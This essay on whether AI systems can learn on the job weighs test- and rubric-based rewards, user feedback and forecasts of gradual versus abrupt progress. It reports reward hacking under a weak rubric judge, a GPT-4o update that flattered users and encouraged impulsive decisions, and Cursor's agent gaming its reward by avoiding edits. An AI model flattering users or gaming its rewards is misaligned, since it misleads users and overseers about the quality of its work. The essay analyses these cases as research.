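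Software tests are among the most trusted automatic checks, but they leave out much of what programmers want. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade solutions to 500 real software problems. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem.

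The maintainers' verdicts were also noisy. When METR gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. The estimate of one half adjusts for this. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

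Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. METR found this fault in only one of 27 issues, so it may be concentrated in the problems that models fail. A model trained on these tests would get no feedback on whether its code is readable, and some of its correct solutions to the hardest problems would be marked wrong. A maintainer's written review provides much of the missing feedback, but a maintainer can't review thousands of attempts.

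In fields without tests, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with rubrics to answer medical and scientific questions. They compared the marks of a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with those of three leading models. In medicine, the share of criteria newly credited by the weak judge that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

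A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics themselves were incomplete. Judges preferred the trained model's answers when they had the rubric and the original model's when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The editor could make the same mistake by writing a checklist for summaries that gives credit for mentioning every important claim but doesn't include whether the summary bores the reader.

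Mahmoud and colleagues also found a useful signal inside the model. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rose with the three leading models' marks (correlation 0.91 to 0.97), and under the weak judge it stopped rising at roughly the right time. The researchers used it only to monitor training, never as a reward. A signal from inside the model may therefore stay reliable for longer if the model isn't trained to increase it.

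### What users' reactions are worth

Ordinary users provide far more feedback than maintainers or experts could. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. On one website, users often praised a model for agreeing to a harmful request.

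They then tested whether training on what the complaints said was useful. A stronger model rewrote answers that had drawn complaints, either after seeing the complaint or from scratch, and smaller models trained on the results. Seeing the complaints usually helped on a test of short questions. It hurt on longer and harder questions, where in the worst case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions already stated exactly what the user wanted, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes followed the stated request less closely.

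*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* offers another explanation, that the models judging such tests fail to notice the improvement. Its experiments included planted errors that a model fixed only when it had feedback. When a large model had written both answers, a strong judge preferred the corrected one just 55% of the time. The judges favoured stylistic changes and tended to miss errors that the large model couldn't fix unaided. On real conversations the figure was 34%, but this is less reliable because the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human reviewers.

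If this is right, some valuable feedback looks worthless because the evaluation is poor. In the same experiments, just telling a small model that something was wrong raised the share of planted errors it fixed from 49% to 60%. Naming the problem raised it to 66%, and explaining the solution raised it to 81%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on real replies. All four improved on the helpfulness test, by between 0.9 and 8.2 points, but the model that gained most got slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming questions.

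Users' approval can be a poor guide to their interests, however. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's rewards, along with several other changes. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users in a small trial had liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt something was wrong. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed to the problem, but doesn't blame them alone. A rating given within seconds can miss the harm from an impulsive decision, which may take months to appear.

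Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about feedback from Cursor's programmers, who are trying to get something done and complain when it doesn't work. But besides the broken tool calls, the company's coding agent learned to exploit its rewards by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the fall in edits and changed the reward. It expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will be judging a finished result.

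Much of what users say is also unsuitable for training a model that everyone shares. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* kept only the 48% of real complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question. It discarded complaints such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should have been vegan. That is reasonable for training a general model, but an assistant learning to work for one editor needs such comments.

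## Which answer makes the arrival gradual and which makes it abrupt

The editor's assistant might start learning from a handful of corrections because developers found a better training method, or because the editor began writing better corrections. A better training method would help assistants in every office at about the same time, while better corrections from one editor would help only that editor's assistant. This is why people who disagree about what limits AI systems often disagree about how suddenly on-the-job learning will arrive. If it arrived abruptly, AI systems would go from barely learning at work to learning about as well as people in most jobs within a few months. If it arrived gradually, the change would take years, with useful partial versions along the way.

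### A simple model of weekly learning

A simple model of what an assistant learns in a week multiplies four quantities:

weekly learning = corrections × usable bits per correction × fraction extracted × fraction kept

Suppose an assistant gets 20 corrections a week, each with 10 usable bits, meaning bits that matter to the job. If it extracts 5% of that information and keeps half of what it extracts, it learns 20 × 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5 bits a week.

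If a new training method raises the fraction extracted to 0.5, every assistant trained that way learns 50 bits a week instead of 5. With one such assistant in each of 100 fields, the weekly total rises from 500 bits to 5,000. Suppose instead that editors learn to write corrections with 100 usable bits each. Their assistant also reaches 50 bits a week, but the other 99 stay at 5, so the total rises only to 545. At one field a month, improving the feedback in all 100 fields would take more than eight years.

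The numbers are invented, and no real training method helps equally everywhere. In the model, an assistant can't extract or keep more than 100% of the information in its feedback, so even a perfect learner would get only 200 bits a week, 40 times as much as before. After that, only more or better feedback would help.

In this model, an improvement in any factor immediately increases weekly learning. If all four factors grow by 20% a year, weekly learning slightly more than doubles every year, and users notice each increase.

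### How one limit can hide progress on the others

A correction has to pass through several steps in order, so the slowest step may set the pace for all of them. Suppose the feedback supplies 200 usable bits a week, the assistant can interpret 100, and training can store only 5:

weekly learning = the smallest of supply, interpretation and storage

The assistant learns 5 bits a week. Doubling the supply of feedback or the assistant's ability to interpret it changes nothing, because storage is the limit. If developers then find a way to store 1,000 bits a week, learning jumps to 100 bits, where interpretation becomes the limit. Users see a twentyfold improvement in one release, although developers did much of the work behind it years earlier.

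*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests AI may be in this position now. An overhang is a stock of progress that has had little effect because something else is missing. The essay argues that lasting weight updates may be closer than most people assume, and that if the new techniques scale and no other major obstacle appears, AI systems could reach human-level ability sooner than expected. But removing a bottleneck produces a jump only if it happens quickly. If storage grew from 5 bits to 10, then 20, then 40, learning would grow at the same rate.

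Experiments offer some support for both the bottleneck model and the product model. On the logic puzzles used by Song and colleagues, detailed critiques didn't help until the training method could retain the information in them, which looks like a bottleneck. In the game designed by Sumers and colleagues, richer messages and better interpretation each raised the score, which looks more like a product. A real job probably combines the two, so flat results on a test of learning are weak evidence that nothing is improving.

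### Four ways a limit could lift

How suddenly AI systems that can learn on the job arrive depends on whether a single change would help in every field. The arrival could therefore be slow even if the limit is inefficient learning, or sudden even if it is weak feedback.

| Main limit | How it lifts | Arrival | Evidence in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | One discovery | Abrupt | People learn very different jobs with the same kind of brain, and a change of training method alone let models keep far more of their experience |
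| Learner | Steady improvement of existing models | Gradual | Newer models began to benefit from practice at games during 2026, with no known change in the basic way they learn |
| Feedback | Better feedback in one field at a time | Gradual | Developers buy expert examples and practice tasks skill by skill |
| Feedback | Models that can judge their own work in any field | Abrupt | Models have improved for a while by marking their own answers, although longer training has often made this fail |

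The gradual improvement of feedback is the best documented of these, because developers already pay for it. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* observes that AI researchers solve the domains they focus on, seldom solve others by accident, and find that each further task costs more to solve. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, as saying that one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one failure in a leading model. If a leading model had 500 such failures in a typical job, one engineer would need about ten years to fix them. At that rate, a company with 10,000 engineers could cover 1,000 jobs in a year, so even this route could be fairly quick if someone paid for it.

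In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that the same spending shows what developers expect, because they wouldn't pay to teach models to use Excel or a web browser if they thought the models would soon learn such things at work. He accepts that, for common tools, it is cheaper to teach a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately, but points out that most jobs depend on skills particular to one company. For example, a biologist he met had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

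This is a good argument that practice environments won't cover most jobs completely. It is weaker evidence of what developers expect, since a company hoping for a breakthrough in three years would still want to sell useful models until then.

Self-verification is an ability of the learner, but it could relieve a shortage of outside feedback in every field at once. If the editor's assistant could reliably tell a good summary from a bad one, it could write a hundred drafts overnight and learn from all of them. This is the least well supported of the four cases, because models that train on their own grades tend to start grading too generously. Even a perfect judge of writing would still need some outside feedback, because it couldn't know that this editor dislikes puns until the editor said so.

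### An early version or a new paradigm

In his June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once they can learn continuously, but he expected that ability to develop gradually. Because developers have strong reasons to release new features quickly, he thought the public would see a "broken early version" and have plenty of warning before any company solved the problem. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

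These two predictions are compatible because an employer's decision to use an AI system can depend on a threshold. A model could tidy Patel's transcripts, but he kept hiring a person because the model never learned his preferences. He might still have hired people if the model had learned half as well as his editors, but switched if it had learned slightly better than they did. If many jobs have similar thresholds, steady improvement in learning could lead to a sudden increase in adoption.

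In December 2025, Patel compared learning on the job to in-context learning. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its context, and developers have been improving this ability ever since. He expected a company to release something in 2026 that it would call continual learning, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Cursor's frequent weight updates resemble the early version he described, since any one person's corrections hardly affect them.

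Patel also doubted that the first company to make progress would gain a large lead over the rest. He expected rivals to try the new feature, work out how it was done and copy it. But his later essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* explains that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months because developers can copy data from a rival's outputs, though they can't copy its training techniques that way. If the breakthrough is a training technique, the first company's lead could last longer than usual.

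Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied under Patel's June 2025 essay that he expected much the same sequence in much less time. In the scenario, developers add a round of training on new data every week and then every day, with the data coming increasingly from real work. An awkward version in early 2027 gives way to better methods by the middle of that year. Kokotajlo gave flexible learning even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, about four years before Patel's date. He reasoned that AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research, so ideas that might otherwise have come in 2032 would arrive within months. Researchers would see every intermediate version, so the arrival would be gradual for them but abrupt for almost everyone else.

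In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks somebody will instead discover a different kind of AI, an algorithm that learns the way the brain does. He expects that once this algorithm did anything impressive, it would need only about 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, compared with the millions of person-years in AI 2027. The transition would take at most about two years and might even happen within one training run. He also guesses that training such a system to human level would take something like one gaming graphics card instead of a data centre.

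His main evidence is that people already have such an algorithm. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and anyone who wants to learn industrial design can start without a research project to adapt the brain to that field first. An AI system with a similar algorithm wouldn't need new training environments for each job either.

Byrnes explains why the last stage would be short by contrasting this algorithm with language models, which became useful quickly by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did with board games. AlphaZero's developers found it hard to reach the level of a skilled player but needed little extra work to go far beyond it.

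The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but not that the last stage of finding one would be short. AlphaZero also had better conditions for learning than any office can offer, because it could play unlimited games against itself under exact rules. And developers might combine parts of the new algorithm with existing language models, in which case users would see weaker versions first.

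Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* questions how new the paradigm would have to be. It lists the main discoveries behind today's chatbots, from neural networks in the 1950s to the Transformer (the design used in almost all language models) in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The human brain is a neural network, so human-level AI will probably use at least the oldest of these ideas. The fewer of them developers have to replace, the more a "new paradigm" would resemble another step in the same series.

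Another objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that late breakthroughs are rare when the potential profit is very large. But he answers that people took a long time to think of putting wheels on suitcases, and that a problem can be very hard even if its solution is simple.

Byrnes also challenges anyone who expects a smooth arrival to name a bottleneck that would let the new kind of AI do impressive things but keep it well short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. If feedback is what limits learning, the bottleneck could be the need for experience that takes years to accumulate no matter how good the algorithm is.

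### Whether AI systems could prepare for work without doing it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI systems, so progress keeps speeding up. Some forecasters expect it to begin inside a few data centres once AI can do AI research without human help. Reed and the research organisation Forethought disagree about whether those systems would soon be able to do all other work too.

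Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that developers lack the data to let them practise most things. The internet contains a lot of writing about most jobs, but few records of the steps people take to do them. He compares learning from such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other jobs are in that position now.

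He says better sample efficiency would not help where there is no relevant data to learn from. In the product model, if there are no corrections, weekly learning is zero however large the other factors are.

Reed also rejects simulation as a substitute. AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether success in a simulated job would carry over to the real one, so they might only be getting better at their own tests. Some of the information doesn't exist anywhere yet, because it depends on what customers and competitors will choose to do. He credits this point to the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, who used it against central planning. He illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, but finds that after about five minutes the plan has almost nothing to do with the game.

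Reed doubts that AI systems could perfect a learning algorithm in isolation and then use it to learn each job when they get there, because they would need a wide range of real problems to tell which algorithm was better. He therefore expects AI companies to take over one industry at a time, perhaps by running businesses themselves.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends that reply. It acknowledges that today's methods would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take decades to collect, but predicts that AI researchers will replace those methods first. Learning algorithms transfer to new tasks much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm could learn both games. Developers designed the Transformer for text and then used it for images, sound and robots, and the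 human brain, which evolved among hunters, can learn string theory.

The AI researchers could therefore develop a learning method on programming and mathematics, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. They could also try it on a few physical tasks, and would keep refining it until it worked on all of them. Forethought sees several ways to reach human sample efficiency:

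- better algorithms for training from scratch
- much better in-context learning
- practice on artificial data
- an entirely new approach

It isn't sure that training from scratch would be enough, but expects some combination to work.

The remaining data would then take only months to collect. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI system would have more than 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. To learn skills specific to one position, it would have to shadow the person who held it, as an apprentice does. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

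Forethought does expect some delays. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it, and no such material will exist for methods that AI systems have just invented. Developers will also find it harder to improve their data once it is better than what the best people can produce. Forethought argues that such problems slow every stage by a similar proportion. If two stages would have taken four months and one month, they might take six months and six weeks, so progress would still speed up. Forethought would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the total time.

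#### Where each argument is strongest

Forethought's examples of transfer are less convincing than they appear. Chess and Go have exact rules that a program can replay at will, so AlphaZero's success at both is weak evidence about jobs that nobody can replay. The Transformer works on images as well as text, but it needs a huge number of images, so a design can transfer without being sample-efficient. In tests by Li and colleagues, self-distillation did well on programming but collapsed on difficult mathematics, and those two fields are much closer to each other than either is to nursing. The brain is a far better example, but it shows only that a widely useful algorithm exists, not that a search through digital tasks would find it.

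Reed's argument also has a gap, because even if the relevant data doesn't exist before deployment, it starts to accumulate as soon as someone does the job. A new hire has no record of the editor's tastes either, and learns them within weeks. An efficient learner that started work in a thousand professions at once could collect feedback in all of them. Progress would have to go field by field only if AI systems still learned inefficiently or if employers were slow to adopt them.

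Recording 1,000 people for four months would also follow each decision for at most four months, whereas watching one person for 300 years could follow it for much longer. This may not matter for a job in which mistakes become obvious within a day, but a company that chooses which drug to develop may wait ten years to find out whether it was right, and recording more people wouldn't shorten the wait. Forethought therefore has the better case for jobs that newcomers master within months, and Reed for work whose results arrive slowly or depend on what other people decide.

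Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* discusses a case in between. Reed imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering an AI system's questions. He suspected that collecting enough data to begin would take months, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take even longer. These delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, said that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods to use directly. Forethought would reply that people learn from equally messy experience, so an algorithm that learns as well as they do could too.

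Companies may also refuse to hand over their records. In Forethought's example, three firms supply bread, butter and cheese to the sandwich industry and earn $1 each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls the one scarce ingredient and takes $4. Each firm would therefore like to be the last holdout, and the deal may collapse even though everyone could gain from it. Forethought still expects most companies to share their data, partly because an AI developer could agree to use it only for the company that supplied it. That would protect the company's secrets, but each AI system would learn from one firm's experience instead of the whole industry's.

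The two sides also disagree about whether AI systems could automate AI research while they still learned less efficiently than people. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. A reader of Forethought's essay raised a related objection, that good judgement about new research may require learning quickly from few examples. Forethought replies that AI systems could make up for this weakness with their speed, numbers and constant checking. But it concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, which has to happen before the rest of its argument applies.

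### What would speed up or slow down a jump

Copies of an AI system can share what they learn much more easily than people can. Patel describes a possible arrangement in which specialised agents bring lessons from their work back to a central "hive mind" model, which trains on all of them together. Suppose 10,000 assistants each learn 5 bits a week and 1% of what each one learns is useful to the others. If no two learn the same thing, every assistant gains about 500 bits a week from the others on top of its own 5. The benefit depends heavily on that 1%, because some lessons, such as how to structure a summary, might help thousands of editors, while others, such as one editor's dislike of puns, would help nobody else. Contracts that forbid training on a customer's data would reduce the sharing further.

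If an office has stored its past corrections, a better learner would bring a more sudden improvement than better feedback would. Suppose the office has kept ten years of corrections at 20 a week, or 10,400 in all, with 10 usable bits each. An assistant that extracts half of this information and retains half of that could learn 26,000 bits as soon as it had read the corrections. At the old rate of 5 bits a week, that would have taken 100 years. An editor who learns to write clearer corrections today doesn't improve the ones from last year. But few offices keep their corrections with the drafts they refer to, and Reed would add that most of what people learn at work never gets written down.

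Computing power could also make a jump very large. In his reply to Patel on Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime and that developers would soon use about 10^27 in one training run:

10^27 / (3 × 10^23) ≈ 3,300

If an AI system could learn as efficiently as the best people while using about as much computing as a brain, a single training run would be enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt thought this would produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. He inferred that AI systems will either remain less sample-efficient than the best people or need more computing than a brain for each thing they learn. He also expected AI systems to automate AI research fully before they matched the best human learners.

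The calculation is rough, since estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. It also counts lifetimes of computing rather than lifetimes of experience. Giving the assistant more chips won't make the editor correct drafts 3,000 times faster. To use the extra computing, an AI system would have to work in many places at once, read existing records or practise on imagined tasks. Its progress would still depend on how much it could learn from these.

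Greenblatt pointed out that learning might spread more slowly if it needed a lot of computing. Suppose one lesson takes an hour on one specialised chip, and a million workplaces each provide 20 lessons a week. Processing all those lessons would occupy about 119,000 chips full time. If each lesson took 100 hours, the total would rise to about 12 million chips, and companies would probably reserve them for the work where a lesson was worth most. An AI assistant for a chip designer might then learn on the job years before one for a newsletter editor, even if both could use the same algorithm.
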